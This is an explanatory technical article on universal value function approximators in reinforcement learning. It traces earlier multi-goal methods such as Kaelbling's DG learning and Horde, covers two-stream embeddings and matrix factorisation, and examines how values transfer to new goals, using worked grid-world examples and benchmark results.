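# Universal value function approximators: learning one value function for many goals, with one agent and with several

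## Value functions, goals and the first attempts to learn many values at once

A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single learned function that estimates how well an agent can pursue any goal in a set from any situation. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues introduced it in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015). It belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) defines the field by the problem of an agent that must learn behaviour through trial and error. The UVFA extends the value function, which covers one task at a time, and followed some twenty years of attempts to learn values for many tasks from the same experience.

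### One agent with one task

A small grid world can illustrate the basic terms. It has nine squares, in columns a to c and rows 1 to 3, named as on a chessboard. A wall separates columns a and b, with a doorway only in row 1. The agent's *state* is the square it stands on. Its *actions* are steps north, south, east or west, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Each step produces a *transition* from one state to the next and a number called the *reward*. In this grid, the same step from the same square always has the same result, but in general the environment fixes only the probabilities of the possible next states. Suppose that stepping onto c3, the top right corner, gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt (an *episode*), and that every other step gives a reward of 0.

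A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards from state s when the agent follows that policy, with later rewards counting less. The reward for the first step counts in full, the next one by a factor γ (the *discount*), the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes a shortest route to c3 has these values:

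| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.59 | 1 | goal |
| **2** | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **1** | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The lowest value is at a3. Although a3 is only two columns from the goal, the agent needs six steps to walk down, through the doorway and up again, so the value of a3 is 0.9⁵.

To choose a step from V, the agent must know where each step leads. A second function, Q(s, a), removes that need: it is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of one state to the values of the states that come next:

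Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and E the average over any randomness in the transition. From a1, the agent should go east, because a step east leads to b1 and is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, while a step north leads into the dead end and is worth 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59.

Chris Watkins turned this equation into a learning rule, *Q-learning*, in 1989. The agent begins with a table of arbitrary numbers, usually zeros, and after every transition moves one entry part of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation:

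Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1; here it is 0.5. The first time the agent steps east from b3 onto c3, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. Later the agent steps north from b2 to b3. This gives no reward, but the best entry at b3 is now 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the entry for that step rises to 0.225. In this way the reward at c3 spreads backwards through the grid, one square at a time. Updating an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It goes back to Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), which proposed that a learner correct each prediction by the next one, without waiting for the final outcome.

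The rule takes the maximum over the next actions, whatever the agent does next, so the update for b2 is the same even if the agent turns back south from b3. The agent can therefore wander at random and still learn the values of the best route. This makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method, meaning that it learns about one policy from experience gathered with another. Watkins proved that the table converges to the true values if, among other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

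An off-policy update needs only the state, action, reward and next state, so old transitions remain useful. A *replay buffer* stores them so that the agent can learn from each one many times. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this buffer in its basic picture of an agent.

A table works for nine squares and four actions, which need 36 entries, but not for a robot with a camera, which will hardly ever see the same image twice. The usual remedy is a *function approximator*, nowadays a neural network Q(s, a; θ) with adjustable parameters θ. Training changes θ to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the Q-learning target. States that look alike then get similar values even if the agent has visited only one of them. But a correction at one state also shifts the estimates at others, including those used to compute the targets. The combination of function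 approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which researchers call the deadly triad, can make the estimates grow without limit.

### Writing a goal as a reward and a discount

So far the goal has been part of the grid. To consider other goals in the same grid, we have to define the goal separately from the environment, using two functions. The *pseudo-reward* R_g(s, a, s′) is the reward a transition would give if g were the goal. The *pseudo-discount* γ_g(s) is the factor that multiplies all rewards received after arriving in s, and it is zero wherever the goal ends the episode. They are called "pseudo" because they don't have to correspond to anything that happens in the environment. For example, the agent may keep walking through a square where the episode is over for the purposes of g.

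Under a policy π, the value of state s₀ for goal g is then

V_g(s₀) = E[ R_g(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ_g(s₁) · R_g(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ_g(s₁) · γ_g(s₂) · R_g(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Once the agent reaches a state where γ_g = 0, every later term is multiplied by zero. A value function of this form is called a *general value function*, which *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) defines using a policy, a reward r, a terminal reward z and a termination function γ, where 1 − γ(s) is the probability of stopping on arrival in s. An ordinary discount of 0.9 then means a 10% chance at each step that the episode ends with no terminal reward. The definition in *Horde* matches the one used here when R_g = r(s′) + (1 − γ(s′)) · z(s′).

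In the simplest case the goal is itself a state, and entering it pays 1:

R_g(s, a, s′) = 1 if s′ = g, and 0 otherwise

γ_g(s) = 0 if s = g, and γ otherwise

With g = c3, this reproduces the table above. With g = a3, it gives a different table over the same squares, with the high values now behind the wall. If moves are deterministic, the optimal value of a square is γ raised to one less than the number of steps to the goal, so each table gives the distance from every square to its goal.

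The definition allows much more than target states. "Stay in row 3" is a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends there and never terminates. Sutton and colleagues give the example of predicting how many more moves a game will last, using a reward of 1 per move and no terminal reward. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), also define goals this broadly, partly because many states can satisfy a goal such as washing the dishes, and one state may satisfy several goals.

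In their definition, the reward and termination depend on the goal, but the transition probabilities depend only on state and action. An agent can therefore learn about many goals from one stream of experience. A step from b2 to b3 is equally valid data whether the agent was heading for c3 or wandering, and a learner that can compute R_g can score that step for any other goal.

### Before 2015: tables, fragments and demons

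Leslie Kaelbling made use of this early. In *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), Kaelbling considered an agent whose goal keeps changing, and introduced a method called DG learning, for "distance to goal". The table has an entry DG(s, a, g) for every state, action and goal state: the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent begins with a. The update follows the pattern of Q-learning, with a cost of one per step and a minimum in place of the maximum:

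DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · ( 1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g) )

where the distance from g to itself is zero. Nothing in the rule depends on whether the agent was heading for g. Kaelbling therefore added *all-goals updating*: after each step, the agent applies the rule for every g in the table. In the nine-square grid one step brings nine updates. The companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993), explains that the extra work does not speed up learning for the goal the agent is pursuing; the benefit comes when the goal changes. Kaelbling reported that the method then needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did.

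The table grows with the square of the number of states. A grid of nine squares needs 324 entries, and a grid of 100 by 100 needs 400 million, with some 40,000 look-ups after every step. To address this, Kaelbling used a hierarchy in which the agent learned exact distances only within its own region and to nearby landmarks, and travelled to distant goals by way of the landmarks. Kaelbling tested this in a grid where a move reached the intended square only one time in five and otherwise landed on one of that square's neighbours. Over runs of 20,000 steps, the hierarchical version ran more than three times as fast and did better early on, but its performance settled at a lower level, in part because the landmarks forced detours.

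Neither version could use similarities between goals. In the table, g is only an index, so what the agent learns about reaching b3 does not change the entries for c3.

In *Structure in the Space of Value Functions* (2002), Foster and Dayan started from the observation that the value functions of one maze share features whatever the goal. In the nine-square grid, for example, the wall between the neighbouring squares a3 and b3 causes a jump in value for both goals. The values are 0.59 and 1 for goal c3, and 0.66 and 0.9 for goal c2. Foster and Dayan fitted a statistical model in which every state s belongs to a few *fragments* with weights w_i(s), which are the same for all goals, and each goal g gives each fragment one number e_i(g). The model's average value for a state is the sum of the products w_i(s) · e_i(g). The fragments followed the rooms of the mazes, although the program was given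 no information about rooms or coordinates. In a maze of 256 states, the value functions of four goals were enough to recover its four rooms.

They then tested whether the fragments help an agent learn. In a two-room maze with 98 states, they extracted four fragments from two goals and trained an agent from scratch on each of the other 96. Agents given the fragments along with the plain state learned faster than agents given no fragments or random ones. In a further experiment, they also described the goal by its fragment and let the agent keep its learned values from one goal to the next. The agent could then reuse some of what it had learned from earlier goals in the same fragment, and it again found new goals in fewer steps.

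Of the three early approaches, this one came closest to providing a value for a goal the agent had never tried. That value was coarse because it reflected only which part of the maze the goal was in, and finer detail still required a table entry for every pair of state and goal. The method also needed finished optimal value functions for the training goals before it could start. Foster and Dayan noted that nearby goals have similar value functions and that their statistical model did not directly use this similarity.

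Horde did not use a table, and it ran on a physical robot. It consists of many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons, each with its own general value function. All the demons receive the same features, computed from the robot's sensors, and each estimates its value as a weighted sum of them, using its own weights. The robot can behave in only one way at a time, so nearly every demon has to learn off-policy, from stretches in which the robot does what that demon's policy would have done. In a 2011 talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton said that the appeal of learning many predictions in parallel had been clear since the 1990s, but that technical problems had prevented it until gradient temporal-difference methods arrived in 2008. Those methods keep off-policy learning stable when the learner approximates its values.

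In one experiment the robot spun on the spot, turning left, turning right or stopping at random, for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second. Eight demons learned from this same experience, each with the goal of maximising a different sensor reading. When the experimenters then let each demon control the robot in turn, all eight performed close to the best possible. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. Halving the experience needed is a modest saving, but the case for Horde rests on using more demons, since the same 100,000 steps could in principle have trained thousands. Sutton and colleagues did run thousands of demons in real time on laptop computers, but the goal-seeking results cover only these eight and one other, which learned to drive towards a light.

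For some years, few researchers followed Kaelbling in updating every goal. Veeriah, Oh and Singh noted in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that earlier work had mostly used small problems and separate tables. They tried updating many goals, though not all, with deep networks and visual input. Matthews and colleagues attributed the decline to the computation required, and in 2026 they removed much of it. Their network takes only the state as input and outputs values for every action and goal at once. With 512 goals in a version of the game Craftax, it ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than going through all the goals one by one. It reached more of the 512 goals than networks that take the goal as an input, but not more on a smaller set of 136, and it did worse on some easy goals.

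Even this network needs a fixed list of goals, with an output for each. Horde and Kaelbling's table have the same limit, and a new demon in Horde starts with all its weights at zero. Lists of goals also grow quickly. If "reach any square in this set" counts as a goal, the nine squares give 511 goals. Suppose the agent has never visited c3 but has learned the way to each of the other eight squares. Its values for the goals b3 and c2 are correct, and a person could guess from them that c3 is about one step further. The agent's values for c3 are still all zero, because a separate function for each goal has no input for the goal's position.

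## One function over states and goals

The UVFA of Schaul and colleagues replaces the list of separate value functions with one function, V(s, g; θ), usually a neural network with parameters θ. It takes descriptions of the state and the goal and returns a single number. If a square is described by its column and row, the input for goal c3 is close to the inputs for b3 and c2, so a network that has learned the values for those goals will tend to return similar values for c3, even if the agent has never been there.

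### What the function estimates

The function should approximate the best achievable value for every goal in a set G:

V(s, g; θ) ≈ V*_g(s) for all states s and all goals g in G

Here V*_g(s) is the value of state s for goal g when the agent follows the best policy for g. The action-value version is Q(s, a, g; θ) ≈ Q*_g(s, a). An agent can use it to pursue any goal in G by taking the action with the highest Q.

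The policy that a UVFA evaluates changes with the goal. In the nine-square grid, a3 and c3 are both three steps from b1, so V(b1, a3) and V(b1, c3) are both 0.81. But the agent has to go west through the doorway to reach a3, and north or east to reach c3. Each value is correct for an agent that heads for that goal, and no single policy achieves both. A demon in Horde can estimate the value of any policy, including a bad one, whereas a UVFA covers only the best policy for each goal. The UVFA therefore needs no further input to describe the policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a UVFA as a single approximator for a family of general value functions, with one member per goal.

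"Universal" means that the function accepts any goal in G, including goals that never came up in training, and returns an estimate, though the estimate may be wrong. A large enough network can represent the correct values for all goals, but whether training finds them depends on the data and on how much the goals have in common. "Universal" doesn't cover other environments. If the doorway moved from row 1 to row 3, the goals would be the same nine squares, but many of the learned values would be wrong, and the function has no input that describes the change. Schaul and colleagues use "task" for problems whose transition probabilities may also differ, and their method relies on structure that such tasks may lack.

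G can contain single states, sets of states, regions of a continuous space, or vectors that describe arbitrary pseudo-rewards. Nine yes-or-no inputs, one per square, are enough to represent any of the 511 sets of squares in the small grid. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give the practical example of a chemical plant controller that has to work for many setpoints, which are target values for quantities such as temperature.

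How goals are described determines which ones look alike before any learning, and this can be misleading. For example, a3 and b3 have neighbouring coordinates, but the agent needs five steps to get from one to the other. A UVFA can learn that their values differ despite their similar coordinates, but it needs examples to do so. Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them. Most of their tests use single states as goals.

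### Joined inputs and separate streams

The most direct design joins the numbers that describe the state s and the goal g into a single vector and feeds that to an ordinary multilayer network. Every layer can mix information from both, so this design assumes nothing about how states and goals interact.

The *two-stream* design keeps them apart for longer. One network, φ, turns the state into an embedding of n numbers, and another, ψ, turns the goal into an embedding of the same length. A simple function h then combines the two:

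V(s, g; θ) = h( φ(s), ψ(g) )

The usual choice for h is the dot product, which multiplies the embeddings number by number and adds up the results:

V(s, g; θ) = φ₁(s) · ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s) · ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s) · ψₙ(g)

For Q-values, φ takes the state and the action together. Foster and Dayan's model had the same form, but it fitted separate numbers for each state and each goal. The networks φ and ψ compute embeddings from a description of the state or goal, so they can also embed states and goals that were not in the training data.

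The two-stream form is also compact. Kaelbling's table for a grid of 100 by 100 squares had 400 million entries. Storing an embedding of seven numbers for each of the 40,000 state-action pairs and 10,000 goals would take 350,000 numbers, and the networks might need fewer. Seven numbers may not be enough for such a grid, however.

When goals are states, both streams receive the same kind of input, such as a picture of a room. The two networks can then share their first layers, so they need to learn only once how to recognise a wall. Schaul and colleagues call this design partially symmetric. Their fully symmetric version uses one network for both streams (φ = ψ) and an h that gives the same result when its two inputs are swapped. It suits environments where travelling between two states takes the same number of steps in either direction. This holds in the nine-square grid, where V(a3, c3)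 = V(c3, a3), but a single one-way door would break the symmetry. If h also depends on the distance between the two embeddings, training gives nearby embeddings to states that are few steps apart.

Most later work joined the state and goal into one input. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, considered the dot product of φ(s, a) and ψ(g) too limited for complex environments. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, reported that every goal-representation method they knew of joins the state and goal before passing them to a multilayer network. However, one of the two learning algorithms they tested has a critic that, like a dot product, is bilinear in the two embeddings. In 2015 the two-stream design had a practical advantage because, if values are sums of products, some of them can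 be worked out from others.

### Filling in a missing value

The doorway in the nine-square grid joins a1 and b1. On the left, a3 is two steps from the doorway and a2 is one step from it. On the right, the goal b2 lies one step beyond b1, and the goal b3 two steps. Suppose we know three of the four values:

| from | to b2 | to b3 |
|---|---|---|
| **a3** | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| **a2** | 0.81 | ? |

Every route from the left to the right passes through the doorway. The number of steps is therefore the distance from the start to a1, plus one step through the doorway, plus the distance from b1 to the goal. Since the value is 0.9 raised to one less than the number of steps, it splits into two factors:

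V(s, g) = 0.9^(steps from s to a1) × 0.9^(steps from b1 to g)

The first factor depends only on the start and the second only on the goal. This is a dot product with embeddings of a single number: φ(a3) = 0.81, φ(a2) = 0.9, ψ(b2) = 0.9 and ψ(b3) = 0.81. Mathematicians say that such a table has *rank one*. Each of its rows is a multiple of every other row, so the missing value must be

0.81 × 0.656 / 0.729 = 0.729

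This is correct, because the agent needs four steps from a2 to b3, and 0.9³ = 0.729. The calculation used only three numbers and the assumption that the table has rank one, without a map.

The assumption fails once we add a goal in the left column. With a3 as a third goal, and a1 and a2 as the starting squares, the values are:

| from | to b2 | to b3 | to a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a2** | 0.81 | 0.729 | 1 |
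| **a1** | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Moving from a2 to a1 takes the agent closer to b2 and b3 but further from a3. If the table had rank one, the value of a1 for goal a3 would have to be 1 × 0.9 / 0.81 = 1.11, which is more than the agent can ever earn. Two numbers per embedding are enough to reproduce the whole table, for example with φ(a2) = (0.9, 1), φ(a1) = (1, 0.9), ψ(b2) = (0.9, 0), ψ(b3) = (0.81, 0) and ψ(a3) = (0, 1).

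In general, the rank of a table is the smallest n for which embeddings of n numbers reproduce every entry exactly. Longer embeddings can fit more tables, but they make missing values harder to infer. Embeddings of two numbers can reproduce any table with two rows and two columns, so with them we could not infer the fourth value from the three we started with.

### Training in two stages

The standard way to train either design is *end to end*. The program picks a state and a goal whose correct value it has, computes V(s, g; θ), and adjusts all the parameters at once to reduce the squared error. For the two-stream design, Schaul and colleagues proposed a different procedure:

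1. Write the known values into a table with one row for each state and one column for each goal, and *factorise* it, which means finding embeddings of a chosen length n whose dot products come as close as possible to the entries. This gives a target embedding for every state and every goal.
2. Train φ to turn the description of each state into that state's target embedding. Separately, train ψ to do the same for the goals.

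An optional third stage trains both networks together, end to end, for fine adjustment.

In the doorway example, the first stage finds 0.9 for a2 and 0.81 for b3 without using the squares' appearance or position. The second stage trains φ to output 0.9 when its input is "column a, row 2". The target numbers are not unique, since doubling φ̂ for every state and halving ψ̂ for every goal gives the same table. This is not a problem as long as both networks learn from the same factorisation.

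If the table is complete, singular value decomposition finds its best approximation of a given rank. For incomplete tables, Schaul and colleagues used OptSpace, an algorithm from Keshavan, Montanari and Oh's *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries* (2009). Keshavan and colleagues proved that the number of entries it needs for a good reconstruction grows in proportion to the rank times the length of the table's side. A table of 10,000 states and 10,000 goals has 100 million entries, but at rank seven some multiple of 70,000 would be enough. The proof assumes that the known entries are a uniformly random sample. An agent's own experience rarely provides one, because the agent visits some states far more often than others. The factorisation also can't produce an embedding for a goal with no known values, because its column is empty, so that embedding has to come from the network ψ.

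Schaul and colleagues measured the speed of the two methods in LavaWorld, a grid world with lava blocks that kill the agent on contact. It can have several rooms, each with a door that transports the agent to the next, and the agent observes only the room it is in. They used a measure called *policy quality*. To compute it, they let an agent choose its actions by a soft-max rule, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher Q-values, and averaged the discounted reward over all starting states. They then scaled the result from 0 for purely random actions to 1 for the same soft-max rule with the exact optimal values. The soft-max rule makes the score change smoothly as the values improve, and it rarely picks an action that leads into lava.

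In two rooms of seven by seven squares, two-stage training needed about a tenth as many training steps as end-to-end training. In their slides for the paper, Schaul and colleagues put the gain at 10 to 100 times. The step count excludes the factorisation, which took orders of magnitude less computation than training the networks.

A likely reason for the difference is that two-stage training gives each network a fixed target. In end-to-end training, the right output of φ depends on the current outputs of ψ, which start out random and change with every step. Two-stage training also has fewer targets to learn, because 98 states and 98 goals give 9,604 table entries but only 196 embeddings. However, the experiment relied on having the optimal values from the start, which an agent that learns from experience does not have.

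In *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, Arora (2024) extended the procedure to agents that first choose an *option*, a ready-made routine that runs for several steps, and then choose individual actions within it. The values depend on the state, goal and option, and at the lower level also on the action, so the table becomes a three- or four-dimensional array. Arora factorised these arrays with PARAFAC, which extends the sum of products to more than two factors, and then trained one network for each dimension. In a grid with four rooms and 25 training goals, embeddings of 50 numbers were enough to reproduce the arrays accurately.

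### How long the embeddings must be

Schaul and colleagues used tables without networks to find out how large n has to be. In a grid with four rooms, they reduced the table to rank three and examined what each of the three numbers represented. One seemed to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together seemed to identify the room, much as Foster and Dayan's fragments had. In a LavaWorld with one room, a plot of the embeddings showed the same loop and dead end as the room.

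Schaul and colleagues then tried ranks up to about 20 and tested the results on values that the factorisation had not used, with ten random splits of the goals into halves. Policy quality rose quickly and levelled off near the optimum at a low rank, while the error in the values kept falling as the rank increased. They chose rank seven, where policy quality was about 90%, for further tests.

In one of these tests, Schaul and colleagues withheld a growing share of the table, up to 80%, and used OptSpace to fill in the missing values at rank seven. Across ten random seeds, policy quality declined gradually and never collapsed. The states and goals were labels without coordinates or pictures, so OptSpace could infer the missing values only from regularities in the table, as in the doorway example. The result therefore concerns new combinations of familiar states and goals. Schaul and colleagues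 used networks in separate tests of goals with no known values.

Later work has made it clearer why a low rank works so well. *Shift Before You Learn* (Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2025) studied a related table, the successor measure. For a fixed policy, it contains the expected discounted number of future visits to each state, so it describes what an agent will do, not the best it could do. The paper showed that low rank is a poor approximation for this table because the first few steps depend on exactly where the agent starts. If the count leaves out those steps, the table is close to low rank. For example, in a random walk through four connected rooms, a table of rank four approximates the transition probabilities arbitrarily closely after enough steps, because by then what matters is mainly which room the walk started in. The doorway example fits this pattern, since a single number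 was enough for goals beyond the doorway but a nearby goal made a second one necessary.

Dubail and colleagues also found that, in a maze with 104 states, policies for reaching goals improved substantially even at small ranks. Leaving out the first steps helped, particularly when they counted coming within two steps of the goal as a success. But when the program learned the table from data, leaving out many steps made the results worse.

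### Why good actions need less accuracy than good values

An agent uses values only to compare actions, so an error in the values matters only if it changes which action ranks highest. This is why policy quality levels off while the values are still improving. If the embedding of one goal were 10% too large, for example, every value for that goal would be 10% too high, but the best action in each state would stay the same.

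Errors that differ between actions can be harmless too. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explained this by the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. From a1, with c3 as the goal, a step east is worth 0.729. The next best action, walking into a wall, wastes one step and is worth 0.656. The gap is 0.073, so the agent still goes east if each estimate is off by less than half of that, about 0.036. When the gap is very small, the agent may well choose the wrong action, but it loses little value by doing so. From b2, steps north and east are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one has the higher estimate.

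A classical worst-case bound, which Farahmand quotes, still allows the policy to lose up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the values, or 18 times the error when γ = 0.9. For problems with two actions, Farahmand proved a better bound, in which the loss shrinks faster than the error if small gaps between the two actions' values are rare. In an example with a chain of 500 states, when the error fell tenfold, the loss fell roughly seventyfold. The proof applies to an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Under the soft-max rule used in the 2015 tests, small errors do change the action probabilities, but only slightly.

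Distant goals are harder because discounting shrinks the value and also the gap between good and bad steps. At 30 steps from the goal, the value is 0.047, and a step in the right direction has a value less than 0.005 higher than a wasted step. Training that minimises the squared error gives little weight to errors of that size. An agent could therefore wander without reaching distant goals and lose little discounted reward. Policy quality is based on discounted reward, so it would show little of this failure. Most routes are short in rooms of seven by seven squares, so the problem probably had little effect on the 2015 results.

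A goal embedding can also give perfect values and still lack the information needed to act. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line that can step left or right. The value of its position depends only on the distance to the goal, so an embedding that contains only this distance gives exact values. But the embedding is the same for a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right. An agent can still tell which way to go by comparing the values of the next positions, but a separate policy network that receives only the embedding cannot. In the paper's simulated tasks with cubes, policies succeeded much less often with embeddings trained to predict values than with embeddings trained to predict actions, even though the values were reliable.

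Large errors in the distances, on the other hand, can have little effect. Sakib and colleagues trained agents on recorded data from simulated mazes and described each goal to the policy by its exact distances from a set of landmarks. They then added enough noise to the large distances to partly reverse the order of the far-away goals. In the largest ant maze they tested, which a simulated four-legged robot has to navigate, success fell by 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with the other, drops too small to distinguish from chance variation. The noise stayed the same throughout training, so each goal still had a recognisable description, and the policy could learn from the data which actions led there.

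## Why values transfer to new goals, and where transfer stops

Four premises together explain why a UVFA's values might be accurate even for goals it has never trained on:

1. The environment works in the same way for every goal.
2. The values for different goals share structure.
3. The description of a goal reveals where the goal fits into that structure.
4. The training goals cover the goal space.

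If all four conditions hold, a new goal resembles some of the training goals, its description shows which ones, and the network can estimate the new goal's values from theirs.

### How each premise can fail

The first premise fails if the doorway in the small grid moves from row 1 to row 3. The goal c3 is then two steps from a3, so the correct value of a3 rises from 0.59 to 0.9. An agent that follows the old values still goes south to a1 and then east, where it walks into the wall forever. The old value of a1 is still correct, because a1 is four steps from c3 in both grids, but the best step from a1 is now north.

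Because of cases like this, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes multi-goal problems, where only the rewards differ, from multi-task problems, where the transitions may differ too. *Universal Successor Representations* (2018) also considers only tasks with the same dynamics, on the grounds that completely unrelated tasks leave nothing to transfer.

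The second premise fails if each goal needs its own separate knowledge. For example, a keypad might open a thousand boxes, each with its own random code. The keypad works the same way for every box, but an agent that has learned 999 codes still knows nothing about the last one. Values transfer more easily in mazes because all routes from one room to the next go through the same doorway. These shared doorways are also why a low-rank table can approximate a maze's values.

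For the third premise, suppose the goals are squares again, but the network receives each as an arbitrary label, such as "goal 7" for c3. The correct values are as regular as before, but if c3 was not a training goal, the network has no basis for placing goal 7 next to b3 rather than in the left column. A few known values would be enough to place it, which is how OptSpace could work with labels in the 2015 tests, but a completely new goal has none.

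Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. Training can use both, but the network's input contains only the description. If the description omits something the achievement function depends on, goals that differ only in that respect give the network the same input. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) attribute the generalisation of UVFAs to the network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions. Successor features instead generalise through reward weights.

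The fourth premise concerns states as well as goals. Suppose the agent has never entered column c. A network trained on goals in columns a and b may well estimate that b3 is one step from c3 and give b3 a value of 1 for the goal c3. If a wall separates the two cells, the agent has to go round through b2 and c2, and the correct value is 0.81. The agent could not have learned this from its experience. An agent that has often walked through column c, but never with a goal there, does have experience of the wall, although the network may still fail to use it.

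### Three tests from 2015

Schaul and colleagues tested transfer in three ways. One was *interpolation*, where the new goals lay among the training goals. They used a one-room LavaWorld and gave the networks the state and the goal as pictures of the room. They trained on a random half of the possible goals, with embeddings of seven numbers. Policy quality was about 90% on the training goals and at most about 30%, the top of the plot's scale, on the other half.

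"Universal Value Function Approximators" describes this level of performance on new goals as useful, but it is at most a third of the training result. Performance fell much more gradually when OptSpace filled in missing entries in a table where every goal had some known values. The difficulty was therefore probably in mapping the picture of a new goal to the right embedding.

In the test of *extrapolation*, the new goals lay outside the region of the training goals. Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room environment and tested on goals in the fourth. Policy quality was 24% ± 8%. The training data included states in the fourth room, but no goals there. The partially symmetric design, in which the state and goal networks share their first layers, allowed the goal network to use what the state network had learned about that room. This probably explains why the result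 was close to the one for interpolation, though the two environments differ too much for an exact comparison.

The third test allowed further training on the new goals. A UVFA that had already learned the training goals needed about 1,000 samples, while a network of the same design trained from scratch needed 100,000.

Transfer is *zero-shot* if the agent pursues a new goal without any training on it. Interpolation and extrapolation are both zero-shot, but their results are weak. The strongest of the three results is the hundredfold saving in further training, so a UVFA of this kind was more useful as a starting point for learning a new goal than as a substitute for learning it.

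### Goals as actions for a planner

Schaul and colleagues also suggested using the values to plan over goals. For any goal g, an agent can follow the UVFA's best actions for g until it arrives. The trip counts as one option, and a planner can choose between goals as an agent normally chooses between actions. In the nine-square grid, a planner could take the agent from a3 to c3 by choosing two goals, b1 and then c3, although the trip takes six steps.

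Intermediate goals set by a planner are most useful when the final goal is distant, because the difference in value between a good step and a wasted one is then tiny. If the planner sets goals five steps away, the difference is 0.066, about 14 times as large as at 30 steps, and errors in the network are much less likely to hide it. The planner can also route the agent to a new goal through familiar ones, so that the agent relies on untested values only for the last stretch. But the planner has to determine which goals are within reach, and if it uses the same UVFA to do so, errors in the values can distort its choice of goals too.

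Arora's hierarchical UVFAs make the values depend on the option. In the four-room grid, the 25 training goals lay in three of the rooms, but the agent could start in any of the four. When tested on three goals in the fourth room, with ten attempts each, the agent needed close to the minimum number of steps. An ordinary two-stream UVFA, which had to fit the state, option and action into a single embedding, did worse and its results varied more. Arora's explanation is that each option had specialised in some of the rooms, so its values in one room did not help predict those of an option that had specialised in another.

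That comparison covers only agents that use options, so it does not show whether a hierarchical UVFA would beat a plain one that chooses single steps. Arora also built hierarchical UVFAs from experience, using a Horde of learners for 15 goals. These UVFAs again reached goals in the fourth room, with somewhat more variation. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each pellet was a goal, Arora trained on 30 pellets and tested on the other 120. The values for the test pellets closely matched the reference values, though Arora shows them for only three pellets.

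### New pairs of start and goal

Unlike the 2015 tests, recent ones mostly use a goal that appears somewhere in the training data but that no recorded attempt reaches from the test's starting point. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes the ability to reach such a goal as *stitching*, where the data cover the whole path, but only in pieces. In the nine-square grid, one recording might run from a3 to b1 and another from b1 to c3, and the test would be to go from a3 to c3.

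*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings that contain no rewards, then must reach five test goals in each task, each from its own starting point. Some of the mazes have two sets of recordings. In one, a skilled but noisy policy travels to random goals all over the maze. In the other, each recording covers at most four maze cells, so the agent may have to combine up to eight recordings to reach a goal. The table gives average success rates for the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. Each figure comes from the best of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested.

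| Maze | Long recordings | Short recordings |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | 96% | 94% |
| **Large** | 91% | 67% |
| **Giant** | 65% | 2% |

Since the mazes are the same, the difference between the columns shows how much performance the agent loses by having to stitch. The loss is negligible in the medium maze and almost total in the giant one. HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) was always the best method, and it works much like the planner described above. One level picks an intermediate goal and the other pursues it, and HIQL derives both levels from a single goal-conditioned value function. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the same idea with a planner that refines its intermediate goals in stages.

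Goals that involved several objects were even harder to reach than distant ones. In tasks where a robot arm rearranges cubes, the best success rate was 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and 0% with four. The recordings show the arm moving random cubes to random places, so they include moves like the ones each task needs, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of cubes.

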